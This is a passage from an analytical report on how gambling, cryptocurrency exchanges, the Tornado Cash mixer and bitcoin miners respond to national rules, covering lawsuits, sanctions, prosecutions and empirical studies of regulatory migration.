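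Earlier private lawsuits offer limited guidance. *A Look at Sweepstakes Casinos* (Meggesto and Patel, 2025) describes a Florida case against VGW in which Worldpay asked the court to dismiss the claims against it because the company named no longer existed after a merger. The court refused, but the merger had no bearing on whether processing the payments was lawful. *VGW Group Secures Dismissal of Ohio Gambling Loss Recovery Action* (2026), an announcement by VGW's lawyers at Orrick, reports that an Ohio claim for players' losses failed because the plaintiff, an entity created to file the lawsuit, had suffered no injury of its own. That objection applies less readily when a state sues to enforce its consumer law.

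Uthmeier has since also told five large advertising platforms that promoting these casinos to Floridians is a crime (Tupikova, 2026, *Florida Gives Google, Meta and TikTok Until 23 October to Stop Sweepstakes*). Private plaintiffs in a class action accuse the rapper Drake and the streamer Adin Ross of luring customers to Stake.us with live-streamed gambling (Loeb & Loeb, 2026, *Class Action Targets Stake.us, Drake and Adin Ross for Illegal Gambling Promotion*).

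Los Angeles has sued Stake.us and the suppliers of its games. The affiliate site sweepstakesites.pages.dev, which carries casino promotions and so has a commercial interest in the industry, reports that the game makers Evolution and Pragmatic Play had begun withdrawing games from sites serving California before a new state law took effect. Popular games may be harder for a gambling site to replace than a web address.

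Florida's two suits were still under way in October 2026, according to ReadWrite's *Florida Sweepstakes Casinos Lawsuits* (2026). Kentucky had sued VGW earlier, and VGW rejects Kentucky's claims. Sweepsy's *Florida Attorney General Sues VGW And Stake, Following Kentucky's Lead* notes that both states went directly to court, while other states began with letters.

### Michigan's letters

In 2023 Michigan joined a group of seven state regulators who told the US Department of Justice that states could not tackle offshore gambling alone, according to the Michigan Gaming Control Board (2023). In mid-2024 the board nevertheless began sending its own letters ordering offshore sites to leave. The first went to Bovada, which left within the board's two-week deadline. The board sent 33 more letters on 8 October 2026.

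By 13 November, Michigan's board counted 166 of the 259 sites it had written to as compliant, or 64%, up from about 50% a year earlier (Miller, 2026, *Michigan says 166 of 259 offshore sites complied*). Tennessee had a similar response from sweepstakes casinos. The Tennessee Attorney General's Office (2025) lists 38, including Stake and Chumba, that said they would comply with its letters.

These results are surprisingly good, given that the states could rarely arrest or fine the companies that received the letters. One likely reason is that obeying costs little. Michigan has about 3% of the American population, so a casino that blocks its residents keeps nearly all its American market and avoids a lawsuit. Obeying a nationwide ban would cost it far more.

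Michigan's count has the same weakness as the European lists. It combines casinos, sports betting sites, sweepstakes sites and poker rooms, and does not show how many residents stopped using them or moved to one of the 93 sites that had not complied. At least one poker room, ACR, reportedly left before the board issued its order, so the order could not have caused its departure, though the wider campaign might have.

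A state can sue a casino over its past business there even after the casino leaves. Utah sued the companies behind Stake in November 2026, four days after the site added Utah to its list of blocked states, according to ReadWrite's *Utah sues Stake four days after the site added the state* (2026). Utah alleges that Stake had run an illegal casino for its residents since 2022.

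## Cryptocurrency since 2013: exchanges, mixers and their developers

Gamblers who pay an offshore casino in cryptocurrency have to buy the coins with ordinary money, and the casino's owners eventually want to sell them. Both usually use an exchange. No bank has to approve a cryptocurrency transfer, which is recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that a network of independent computers maintains. But few landlords or car dealers take bitcoin, so a hacker with stolen coins needs a buyer. Exchanges have bank accounts and can ask customers who they are, which makes them cryptocurrency's closest equivalent to the card networks that spammers depended on.

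An exchange also sees trades that nobody else can. According to OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, Binance, the largest exchange, pooled its customers' coins in shared wallets. It recorded trades between customers by changing the balances in its own books, so the trades never appeared on the blockchain.

### Customer checks and the travel rule

In March 2013 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury unit that polices money laundering, announced that businesses exchanging virtual currency for customers were money transmitters under existing law. Like Western Union, they had to register, run an anti-money-laundering programme and report suspicious transactions. People who bought coins only to spend them had no such duties. The rules also covered foreign firms that did a substantial part of their business in the United States, so incorporating abroad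 did not by itself exempt an exchange.

Since the 1990s, American financial firms have also had to pass on the sender's details with any transfer of $3,000 or more, a duty known as the travel rule. FinCEN confirmed in 2019 that the rule covered cryptocurrency. That June the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, called on countries to impose a similar duty on exchanges, with a threshold of about $1,000.

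Suppose Ana sends $5,000 in bitcoin from an exchange in London to Ben's account at an exchange in Tokyo. Ana's exchange must give Ben's exchange both customers' names and Ana's account details. It does this through a separate channel, since a bitcoin transfer carries no names. Ben's exchange can then check Ana against sanctions lists and later tell the police who sent the money.

Like the signatures that American phone carriers attach to calls, these records need a firm at each end that cooperates. If Ben keeps his coins in a wallet on his own phone, there is no second firm to receive the records. If his exchange is in a haven that ignores the rule, Ana's exchange may get no answer.

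### Exchanges that claimed to be nowhere

BitMEX, which Arthur Hayes, Ben Delo and Samuel Reed launched in 2014, let customers bet on the price of bitcoin with borrowed money. It was registered in the Seychelles, and for years customers needed only an email address to trade. According to the American indictment, Hayes joked that bribing the authorities there cost "a coconut". But BitMEX had American customers and an office in New York, and Reed lived in Massachusetts, where the FBI arrested him in October 2020. Hayes and Delo later flew to the United States to face the charges.

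The company agreed in 2021 to pay $100 million to American regulators. Its three founders pleaded guilty the following year to failing to run an anti-money-laundering programme. Each agreed to pay $10 million, and none went to prison.

Binance, which Changpeng Zhao founded in 2017, claimed to have no headquarters. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, alleged that Zhao had described the headquarters as wherever he happened to be. The CFTC dealt with the lack of a stated headquarters by suing Zhao, a former compliance chief and several Binance companies together, as its *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* records.

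In 2019 Binance announced that it would block American customers and opened a separate exchange for them, but it kept many of the most valuable ones. The Justice Department's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution* describes a plan to help these customers open new accounts in the names of offshore entities and transfer their holdings to them. Staff also phoned some customers and encouraged them to suggest that they were outside the United States. This was regulatory arbitrage only on paper, because the customers and their money stayed where they were.

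Binance began asking every user for identification in August 2021, but let people trade without supplying it until May 2022. One compliance employee joked in writing that Binance needed a banner welcoming people who found it too hard to launder drug money elsewhere. The exchange's system matched buyers with sellers only by price and time, so it paired Americans with people in Iran in trades worth over $898 million. The Treasury counted 1.67 million trades that broke sanctions, in a release the IRS republished as *U.S. Treasury announces largest settlements in history* (2023).

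In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4,316,126,163, consisting of a $2.5 billion forfeiture and a $1.8 billion fine. The Justice Department credited about $1.8 billion of this towards the regulators' settlements, so the penalties announced by different agencies overlap. FinCEN also required Binance to leave the United States completely and accept five years of outside monitoring. The settlement covered a large part of the market, since Binance handled more daily volume than roughly the next nine exchanges combined, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order* (2023).

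American customers gave the United States its claim to jurisdiction, but that alone would not have made anyone pay. Zhao lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, and still flew to Seattle to plead guilty, whereas Cohen's partners had stayed in Antigua. The difference is probably that an exchange of Binance's size needs banks, as well as large traders who will not deal with a firm under indictment. Binance had become an elephant in Swire's sense, regardless of where its founder said it was based.

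Binance's $4.3 billion penalty was a weaker deterrent than its size suggests. The Justice Department put the exchange's profit from American users at over $1.6 billion. By the deterrence formula, the penalty outweighs that gain only if the chance of paying it exceeds about 37%, so an exchange that put the chance at 25% would still have expected to profit. Zhao served four months in prison in 2024. President Trump pardoned BitMEX and its founders in March 2025 and Zhao that October, which gives other founders less reason to fear punishment.

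### A mixer that nobody runs

Because a blockchain is public, anyone who learns that an address belongs to a thief can follow the coins, and an exchange can refuse them. A mixer hides the trail by pooling many people's coins and paying each person back from the pool.

The early mixers were businesses, and the usual conduct rules worked on the people who ran them. The appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran Bitcoin Fog, and found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. In May 2022 the Treasury imposed sanctions on Blender.io, another mixer whose operators could switch it off.

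Tornado Cash, which launched in 2019, is a set of programs on Ethereum, a blockchain that can run software as well as record payments. To hide where 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, came from, a user has her computer choose a random secret and derive a code that does not reveal it. She sends the code and exactly 100 ether to a pool, and the program adds the code to a list of deposits. Later she gives the program a new address and a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that she knows the secret behind one of the codes without showing which. The program pays 100 ether to the new address and records that the secret is spent.

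The new address still needs some ether to pay the network's fee, and sending it from the old address would reveal the link between the two. Most users therefore have a middleman, called a relayer, submit the withdrawal for a share of the money.

Every deposit in a pool is the same size, so the user's protection comes from the number of other deposits. *Tornado Cash is coming back?*, an analysis of seven years of Ethereum records by the blockchain data firm Bitquery, gives the example of a pool with a thousand unclaimed deposits, where an observer knows only that a withdrawal belongs to one of the thousand. If the pool holds nine, the observer has only nine deposits to consider.

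At first the developers could change the pools' code. In 2020 they used a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants to permanently give up this control over at least twenty of the programs (Judge Willett, *Van Loon v. TREA*, 2024). After that nobody could alter or withdraw those programs, just as nobody can recall an open-weight AI model once people have downloaded it.

### Sanctions on software

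On 8 August 2022 OFAC added the Tornado Cash website, 37 of its programs and a donation address to the American sanctions list. OFAC said that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, including $455 million that the North Korean hacking group Lazarus had stolen, according to *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*, a Reuters report on Fidelity's site.

The Treasury's $7 billion can't all have been criminal money, because it was roughly the total of all deposits ever made. Bitquery's quarterly figures add up to about $7.4 billion of deposits by June 2022. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) cites economists writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis who estimated that about 70% of the volume was not illicit. That would leave around $2 billion of illicit money, still a large sum for one service.

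The sanctions did not change the code, and the pools kept working throughout, but use fell sharply. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) tracked deposits for the first eight weeks. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) studied Ethereum for the New York Federal Reserve in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, and Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) compared three blockchains in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*.

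| Source | What it measured | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Brownworth and colleagues | Transaction volume across the Ethereum pools | About 72% |
| *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* | Ether deposited per day | About 83% |
| Bitquery | Number of deposits on Ethereum after two months | About 90% |
| Cristodaro and colleagues | Weekly transactions on three blockchains after a month | Over 90% |
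| Wu and Bear | Daily transactions in the original pools | 97% |

The figures differ partly because their baselines do, and at least one baseline is wrong. Cristodaro and colleagues give an average of more than 3,800 deposits a week on Ethereum before the sanctions, but they count only about 202,000 deposits there up to June 2025. Even if all of those had come before the sanctions, the average would have been under 1,500 a week. Bitquery's counts fell 87%, from 22,498 deposits in the second quarter of 2022 to 3,004 in the fourth. A fall of between 70% and 90% seems the safest estimate.

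Brownworth and colleagues found that groups further from the user cooperated less with the sanctions. Users themselves reacted most. Relayers, who were identifiable and had something to lose, also reacted quickly. Three of the largest sent their last transaction within days, and Bitquery found that seven of the ten biggest never returned. Major wallet providers disabled access to the site or displayed warnings.

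The sanctions had a mixed effect further from the user, among the firms that add transactions to the ledger. A transaction takes effect only when someone includes it in a block, a batch of entries added to the ledger. Ethermine, a large block producer, stopped processing Tornado Cash transactions. Others continued, and the share of blocks containing these transactions generally rose in the following months. Earlier research had found that the transactions were delayed by only seconds. After a federal judge upheld the sanctions in August 2023, several large block builders stopped including them, and two firms came to produce over half of the blocks that still contained them. Because those blocks earned lower fees than others, Brownworth and colleagues concluded that the remaining builders were acting on principle and not for profit.

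This is close to what Goldsmith predicted in 1998. The United States could not reach the software, but it could more easily reach the people around it, and using the pools became burdensome enough to deter most people.

### Who left and who stayed

The sanctions disproportionately drove away lawful users. Wu and Bear found that the share of depositors whose money came from an exchange that runs compliance checks fell from about 14% before the sanctions to under 3% afterwards. The remaining depositors moved faster, often making their first deposit within a day of creating a wallet, which is consistent with people trying to avoid identification. Other research they cite found that attackers still used Tornado Cash in 78% of Ethereum security incidents up to mid-2025.

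New users also arrived while the sanctions were in force. In the first eight weeks, 487 addresses deposited about $63 million, and only 75 of them had used Tornado Cash before. Some of the others may have belonged to old users with new addresses.

The sanctions hurt lawful users. Tyler Almeida, one of the six people who sued over them, had used the mixer to keep Russian hackers from tracing his donation to Ukraine. Average daily use of all Ethereum privacy services, most of which were not under sanctions, fell by 48%. Many users later moved to Railgun, which in 2023 began checking deposits against lists of addresses linked to hacks, scams and sanctions. Railgun's share of mixer transactions on Ethereum rose from 13% in 2022 to about 70% in 2025. The checks depend on the analysis firms that maintain the lists, and a mistake can shut out an innocent user.

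Some hackers also moved to other mixers, which the authorities then sanctioned or seized. By 2025, according to Wu and Bear, the most sophisticated had largely given up on mixers and were passing coins between blockchains and through exchanges that run as software. The sanctions raised their costs, but much of the laundering moved elsewhere, and no study has managed to measure how much stopped. Cristodaro and colleagues add that they had no similar unsanctioned mixer for comparison.

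### The appeal and the return

The six users, whose lawsuit the exchange Coinbase financed, argued that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. American sanctions law lets the president block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit appeals court agreed with the users. Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024) explains that the court did not consider the code property because nobody could own it or exclude others from using it. Judge Willett called the Treasury's concerns about money laundering undeniably legitimate but left it to Congress to update the law.

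According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the ruling's reasoning would probably not protect a network whose organisers can still change it or block people from using it. Developers therefore gain legal protection by giving up control, including the ability to stop a thief.

The U.S. Treasury told the trial court that it had taken Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on 21 March 2025 (*Notice*, 2025). Roman Semenov, one of the founders, stayed on the list. OFAC (2025) published the removal together with an updated entry for an individual whose property remained blocked.

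Cristodaro and colleagues, whose data end in June 2025, saw no resurgence in the use of Tornado Cash. Bitquery found that deposits rose 69% in April and that the number of depositing wallets more than doubled. These findings are compatible, since a 69% rise from a very low level is hard to see next to the peaks of 2022. Later figures confirmed the upturn Bitquery had found, and in July 2026 Tornado Cash had its busiest month ever, with 11,419 deposits.

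Almost two-thirds of these deposits went into the smallest pool, which takes a tenth of an ether at a time, and together they made up under 1% of the money. The mixer still had about a third fewer users than at its old peak, and the hundred largest wallets supplied 42% of the ether, up from 24% before the sanctions. DL News' *Tornado Cash volumes hit record high* linked a $400 million wave of deposits to wallets tied to one cryptocurrency project. On 23 July 2026 a single hacker sent $44 million through the pools in under two hours, most of that day's total, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026).

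### Trying the developers

Tornado Cash had three founders, and how far prosecutors got with each depended mostly on where he was. Police in the Netherlands arrested Alexey Pertsev in August 2022, and a court there later convicted him of money laundering. He was appealing in August 2025, according to media reports cited by the law firm Willkie (2025). Semenov, a Russian citizen, faces American charges but has not stood trial. Roman Storm lived in the United States, and prosecutors in New York charged him in 2023.

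In August 2025, after a four-week trial, a jury found Storm guilty of conspiring to run a money transmitting business that moved criminal proceeds, which the Justice Department put at more than $1 billion. The jurors could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions evasion charges. In March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on those two charges, according to The Block's *US prosecutors seek October 2026 retrial for Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm* (2026). Judge Katherine Polk Failla has since set the retrial for 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Storm's request to be acquitted on every charge was still pending when she set the date.

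The two sides disagree about what Storm was running. Prosecutors stress that people controlled parts of Tornado Cash, such as the website, and that its founders made money from it. The defence replies that nobody could control the pools after 2020, so Storm could not have stopped the North Koreans. Both descriptions are accurate, but of different parts of the system. Storm at most enabled the hackers' thefts, but like the operator of OnlyFake, he was the principal offender in the supply offence of which the jury convicted him.

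Storm's lawyers also argue that prosecutors did not prove criminal intent and should not have brought the case in New York. DL News' *Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm faces retrial* suggests that another of Failla's decisions hints at sympathy. In March 2026 she dismissed a suit that traders had brought against the creators of Uniswap, an exchange that runs as software, after losing money on fraudulent coins there. But that was a civil claim by customers, and a judge can easily excuse Uniswap's creators without excusing someone who allegedly knew whose money was passing through.

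No verdict will shut down the mixer's pools. A conviction can deter other developers, but some of them may have been planning lawful privacy tools.

### The April 2025 memorandum

On 7 April 2025 Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, told federal prosecutors to stop using criminal cases to regulate cryptocurrency. They should instead prosecute people who defraud investors or use digital assets for crimes such as terrorism, trafficking and hacking. The Justice Department would pursue the money of cartels and terrorists but "will not pursue actions against the platforms that these enterprises utilize", according to a passage quoted in Hunton's *Department of Justice Changes Course on Digital Assets*. The department would generally not target exchanges or mixers for what their customers did.

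Few governments have said so plainly that they prefer conduct rules to enabling-service rules. Blanche called the previous approach "a reckless strategy of regulation by prosecution" and left supervision of the industry to regulators. According to Bloomberg Government's *Justice Department Scales Back Cryptocurrency Enforcement*, he also disbanded the department's cryptocurrency enforcement team, which had worked on the Binance case, and ordered prosecutors to close investigations that did not fit the new priorities.

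The change was narrower than its language suggested. Congress had not repealed any duty, so exchanges still had to check customers, and FinCEN could still fine those that did not. Prosecutors could still charge licensing and bank-secrecy offences if the violation was wilful, as Money Laundering News' *A New Era for Digital Assets* (2025) explains. That exception might well have covered Binance, which had admitted wilful violations. Cohen, Wible and colleagues' *DOJ Announces Policy Ending “Regulation by Prosecution” of Digital Assets* found the exception unclear for cases against exchanges. The law firm Pillsbury expected the change to have little practical effect on prosecutions.

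Storm's case supports this. Before the trial, prosecutors dropped the part of the licensing charge that was based on a failure to register. They kept the part about moving money he knew to be criminal, which led to the only conviction. The two developers who ran Samourai Wallet, a bitcoin mixing service, pleaded guilty in July 2025 and received sentences of five and four years. In August a senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, told an industry audience that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. In practice, the policy seems to leave a platform fairly safe only if it does not know about its customers' crimes, which gives firms some reason not to look for them.

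### Freezing coins and counting crime

The American crackdown on scam rings and the seizures that went with it fit the memorandum's priorities. Private firms were able to help because much criminal money now moves in stablecoins, tokens that a company promises to redeem for a dollar each and can usually freeze at any address. Tether, the largest issuer, had frozen more than $3 billion by the end of 2025. The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, requires issuers under American supervision to be able to carry out lawful orders to freeze or seize coins.

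The Tornado Cash pools give a rough idea of how much an issuer's control matters. Circle froze its dollar tokens at the sanctioned addresses in August 2022. Bitquery found that the pools for dollar stablecoins then received no deposits for two years, while the pools for ether, which has no issuer, stayed in use. Ether was always the more popular currency there, so the freeze may not explain all of the difference, but few people would deposit money that a company could freeze overnight.

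Freezing stablecoins is quick, needs no arrest, and works even when the thief is in a haven. It also affects people who received stolen coins innocently, and they may have to persuade a company in another country to release the money. Thieves can avoid a freeze by swapping stablecoins for ether before anyone notices.

It is hard to tell whether illicit use has fallen. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency for governments and banks, first estimated that illicit addresses had received $24.2 billion in 2023. A year later, after identifying more such addresses, it raised the figure to $46.1 billion. Its first estimate for 2025 was at least $154 billion, 162% more than the year before, though still under 1% of the transactions it tracked.

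Most of that rise came from sanctioned entities, a part of the count that depends on the law as well as on behaviour. When a government sanctions a busy service, all its later business counts as illicit, even if its customers do nothing new. The estimates also leave out money from ordinary crimes, such as street drug sales, that criminals later convert into cryptocurrency, because the blockchain does not show where that money came from. The 2025 figure is therefore weak evidence that Blanche's memorandum either raised or lowered illicit activity.

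### Operation Choke Point and lost accounts

The memorandum drew on an older complaint that officials use banks to punish businesses they dislike. In 2013 the Justice Department began an investigation called Operation Choke Point and sent subpoenas to more than fifty banks and payment processors. A dishonest merchant who has someone's account number can take money from the account directly, and the merchant's bank sees how many of the merchant's withdrawals are returned as unauthorised. Investigators reasoned that a bank ignoring a high rate of returns was helping the fraud. Many of the merchants they had in mind were online payday lenders, some of which had set up offshore to avoid state limits on interest.

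Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina agreed in January 2014 to pay $1.2 million. Holding the bank responsible was sound as an enabling-service rule against fraud, because the bank had the evidence and the fraudster might be out of reach.

The operation drew criticism for its effect on lawful merchants. In 2011 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, had published a list of merchant types it associated with high risk, which included ammunition and tobacco sellers as well as Ponzi schemes. Republicans in Congress accused the FDIC and the Justice Department of pressing banks to drop whole industries, and payday lenders sued. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department declared the operation over in 2017.

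Nobody knows how many honest businesses lost accounts. The critics collected examples, but banks rarely explain why they close accounts, and the law forbids them to reveal that they have reported a customer as suspicious. Cryptocurrency firms complained of the same treatment after 2022, calling it "Operation Choke Point 2.0". Letters that Coinbase obtained through a lawsuit showed that the FDIC had asked some two dozen banks to pause or hold off on cryptocurrency business. The letters are better evidence of official pressure than any from the original operation, but they don't show how many accounts banks closed as a result.

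On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, that told regulators to stop citing "reputation risk" in supervising banks and to look for banks that had turned customers away for political or religious reasons, or because the bank disfavoured their lawful business. Banks were to judge each customer individually. That December the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency reported that the nine largest national banks had restricted whole industries, including cryptocurrency, firearms and tobacco.

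An order like this changes a cautious firm's best policy. The card processor that faced a $1 million penalty did best to drop anyone more than 1.5% likely to be a fraudster. If it also expected to lose $10,000 each time it wrongly dropped an honest customer, its best threshold would rise to about 6.2%. Both honest customers and fraudsters between the two thresholds would then keep their accounts.

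The order protects only lawful businesses, and a bank can't always tell which ones are lawful. In 2026, a processor that kept a sweepstakes casino as a customer could end up in court in Florida. If it dropped the casino and the games turned out to be legal, federal regulators could question it about fair access.

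## Do rules drive services abroad? Measurements since 2018

Cases like Binance and McColo can make moving abroad look typical, because services that stay and obey a new rule seldom make the news. Since 2018, researchers have studied many countries to see whether rules drive services abroad. Most have focused on cryptocurrency, where trading leaves detailed records and a business can change countries cheaply.

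### Four kinds of move

A service can move abroad in four ways. The company can register in another country, or move its servers and staff there. Its customers can switch to a foreign provider, or lose the service when the company withdraws. The harm can also move from one country's residents to another's.

A service's registration, staff, servers and customers often move separately. BitMEX was registered in the Seychelles but had an office in New York. PartyGaming gave up its American customers but stayed in Gibraltar. Spammers who lost McColo's servers rented others and kept sending to the same inboxes. To protect residents and jobs, governments need to know where the harm and the staff went, but company registrations are easier to count.

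*Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Off-shore Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2026), by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), distinguishes an exchange's home, the country under whose laws it exists, from its hosts, the countries where it actively finds customers. FATF's standards require countries to license or register exchanges that incorporate there, but let them decide whether to license foreign exchanges that serve their residents. If a country licenses only local companies, an exchange can escape its rules by registering abroad and still keep its customers. If the country licenses every exchange that serves its residents, registering abroad helps only when the regulator cannot enforce the rule.

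### When moving pays

A firm deciding whether to leave has to compare the yearly cost of complying with the yearly cost of going. Going costs money for lawyers, offices and staff, and may also cost the firm customers in its home market, the country it leaves. If C is the yearly cost of compliance, M the yearly cost of moving, P the yearly profit from the home market and s the share of that profit the firm would lose, moving pays when

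C > M + (s × P).

Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year in profit from its home market and would pay $2 million a year to comply with the rules there or $0.5 million a year to move abroad. If moving would also lose it 30% of that profit, the total cost of moving is $3.5 million a year, so staying and complying is cheaper. If it would lose only 5%, moving costs $1 million a year in total and saves the firm $1 million a year. The two options cost the same when the loss is 15%.

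The state mainly influences s, which depends on whether it can block the firm's website, stop its payments or keep it out of app stores. Threatening to do so deters the firm only as far as the firm believes the threat. If the state shuts out one in ten departing firms, the expected loss is 10% of the profit, and moving is still profitable.

The size of the home market matters too. If it brought in only $1 million, the firm would gain by leaving even if it lost every customer there, because leaving would cost $1.5 million and complying would cost $2 million. A small country can therefore lose the firm even if it closes its market completely.

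A firm whose whole business is illegal can comply only by closing, which would cost it its full $10 million profit. Moving abroad is therefore worthwhile if it can keep just over 5% of that profit. So a criminal firm may move abroad while a lawful company stays, even when both face the same rule, enforced equally well.

### Market reactions to regulatory news

In *Regulating cryptocurrencies*, an article for the Bank for International Settlements, Auer and Claessens (2018) tested the common belief that national rules could not affect a currency without borders. They measured how the price of bitcoin changed around 151 news events about regulation that Reuters reported between 2015 and June 2018.

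Bitcoin's price fell 3.12% on average in the 24 hours around unfavourable news about regulation and rose 1.52% around favourable news. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to allow a bitcoin fund on a stock exchange in March 2017, the price dropped 16% in five minutes. News of bans, or of treating coins as securities, had the largest effects, while general warnings to the public had none. The number of transactions and active addresses also fell after unfavourable news.

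If traders could easily escape a national rule by trading elsewhere, news of it should hardly have affected the price. Auer and Claessens attribute the reaction to traders' dependence on banks. People need a regulated firm to turn their money into coins, and they may need a bank account in a foreign country to use an exchange there. Bitcoin sometimes cost over 50% more in South Korea than in the United States, a gap that traders would have closed if they could easily have bought in one country and sold in the other.

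Some trading crossed borders in January 2017, when China hinted at strict regulation and bitcoin trading shifted heavily towards other Asian currencies. But most of the study's evidence is about prices, which reflect investors' expectations and cannot show whether anyone moved.

### Traders who stayed

In *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets*, Feinstein and Werbach (2021) looked for direct evidence that regulation drives trading abroad. They compared dozens of major regulatory actions in six large markets, including the United States, China and Japan, with trading in bitcoin and ether on 56 exchanges. If a rule drove traders away, trading on exchanges in that country should have fallen unusually far just after it.

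*The Dog that Didn't Bark*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that new licences, money-laundering rules and prosecutions had almost no effect on trading. It argues that traders can easily switch exchanges, so if even they do not leave, fears that less mobile industries will leave may also be exaggerated.

The estimates were too imprecise to support such a broad conclusion. *Does Regulation Chill Cryptocurrency Trading?* (The Regulatory Review, 2020) acknowledges that for some American actions they could not rule out either a complete halt in trading or more than a doubling. They could easily have missed the effect of a rule that drove away a fifth of a country's traders. The estimates also covered only the two largest coins, and the article notes that a few outright bans had affected trading and that some American exchanges avoided listing newer coins.

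Their argument also assumes that switching is easy, which conflicts with Auer and Claessens's findings. A trader who needs a foreign bank account to leave may dislike the new rule but stay because leaving is difficult.

In the Banque de France working paper *Bitcoin Market Segmentation and Regulatory Effect*, Dufouleur (2026) measured how separate national bitcoin markets were by the gap between the local price, converted into dollars, and the American price. If a bitcoin costs $100,000 in the United States and the equivalent of $103,000 elsewhere, the gap is 3%. Dufouleur compared bitcoin prices in 22 currencies from September 2013 with the dates on which cryptocurrency rules took effect in 28 countries.

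Countries with more rules had smaller gaps, especially if they had extended their banking or securities laws to cryptocurrency. Countries with partial bans, which mostly stopped banks from dealing in cryptocurrency, had larger gaps. Dufouleur suggests that clear rules make a market more trustworthy and so encourage cross-border trading, while cutting off the banks isolates the market. The effects appeared only over the long run. Feinstein and Werbach looked for changes immediately after each action, so they could have missed slow ones.

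Money-laundering rules were associated with lower local prices, and Dufouleur infers from this that users often migrate to countries that protect their anonymity. The data do not show such migration. Lower prices suggest weaker local demand, but buyers may have stopped buying instead of going abroad. The index also gives minor guidance the same weight as a major statute, and countries that write more rules may differ in other ways that bring their prices closer to American prices.

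### Coin offerings that registered elsewhere

New ventures moved more readily than traders, at least on paper. In an initial coin offering, a venture raises money by selling digital tokens to the public. In July 2017 the SEC reported that the tokens of one project, the DAO, were securities, which implied that many other offerings had to follow American securities law. Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, counted offerings by region from 2014 to 2021 and found that after the report Europe gained about 14 more a month than other regions.

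Much of Europe's growth matched growth in the rest of the world. Europe went from 2.6 offerings a month to 18.7, roughly a sevenfold rise, while the average for the other regions went from 0.5 to 2.7, more than fivefold. If Europe had grown only as fast as the others, it would have reached about 14 a month, so only four or five of the additional monthly offerings came from its faster growth. Its share of the world total rose from 43% to 50%. Sharma and colleagues also found an effect with methods that allow for proportional growth, but subtracting the other regions' average increase from Europe's gives about 14 additional offerings a month, which makes the shift look larger than it was.

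The same calculation for North America showed a small relative gain, although the region should have fallen behind others if projects had left the United States in large numbers. Leaving out Switzerland, Britain, Estonia, Malta, Cyprus and Gibraltar cut the European estimate from 13.9 to 5.7, so much of the growth was in places that had become centres for the business. Where it could, the study assigned each project to the country where its company was registered, but Sharma and colleagues caution that people may have worked elsewhere. They make no strong claim that the SEC's report caused the change.

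China and South Korea banned coin offerings in September 2017, two months after the SEC's report, which makes the report's effect harder to isolate. Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker, in *Ban, Boom, and Echo!*, studied up to 108 countries and estimated that the bans raised the number of offerings elsewhere by 83% at first, after which it fell by 21% each quarter. The early increase came mainly from projects that reviewers rated poorly, and the total amount raised did not increase similarly.

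The increase abroad may not have been relocation. Bellavitis and colleagues think that entrepreneurs in other countries rushed to sell before their own governments copied the bans. The study controlled for the price of bitcoin and public interest in offerings, but the bans came during a worldwide boom in cryptocurrency and could have affected every other country, which left no unaffected group for comparison. Its results suggest that a ban can increase poor-quality offerings abroad for a few months, which matters to foreign buyers even if no company moves.

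### China's mining ban

In June 2021 China banned bitcoin mining, in which specialised computers compete to add blocks to the ledger and earn new coins. Many miners join pools, which share earnings among their members. Researchers at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance used the locations that pools recorded for their members to estimate each country's share of the computing power used for mining. The figures below come from *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) and *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2022).

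| Month | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

China's share had already fallen by almost 30 percentage points before the ban, so the ban explains only part of the shift. Still, the recovery in worldwide computing power shows how mobile the industry was. The total reached its low point on 27 June 2021. By that December it had more than tripled and was almost back to its level before the ban.

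The August figure of zero is almost certainly wrong. In September the Chinese share jumped to 22.3%, and nobody could have built so many hidden mining sites in a month. The Cambridge researchers think many miners stayed in China and used proxy services to appear to be abroad, then became less cautious. Some of the machines that seemed to move to other countries that summer therefore probably never left China. The same data showed 3% of mining in Germany, where the researchers knew of no significant activity. The early sample also covered only about 37% of the network.

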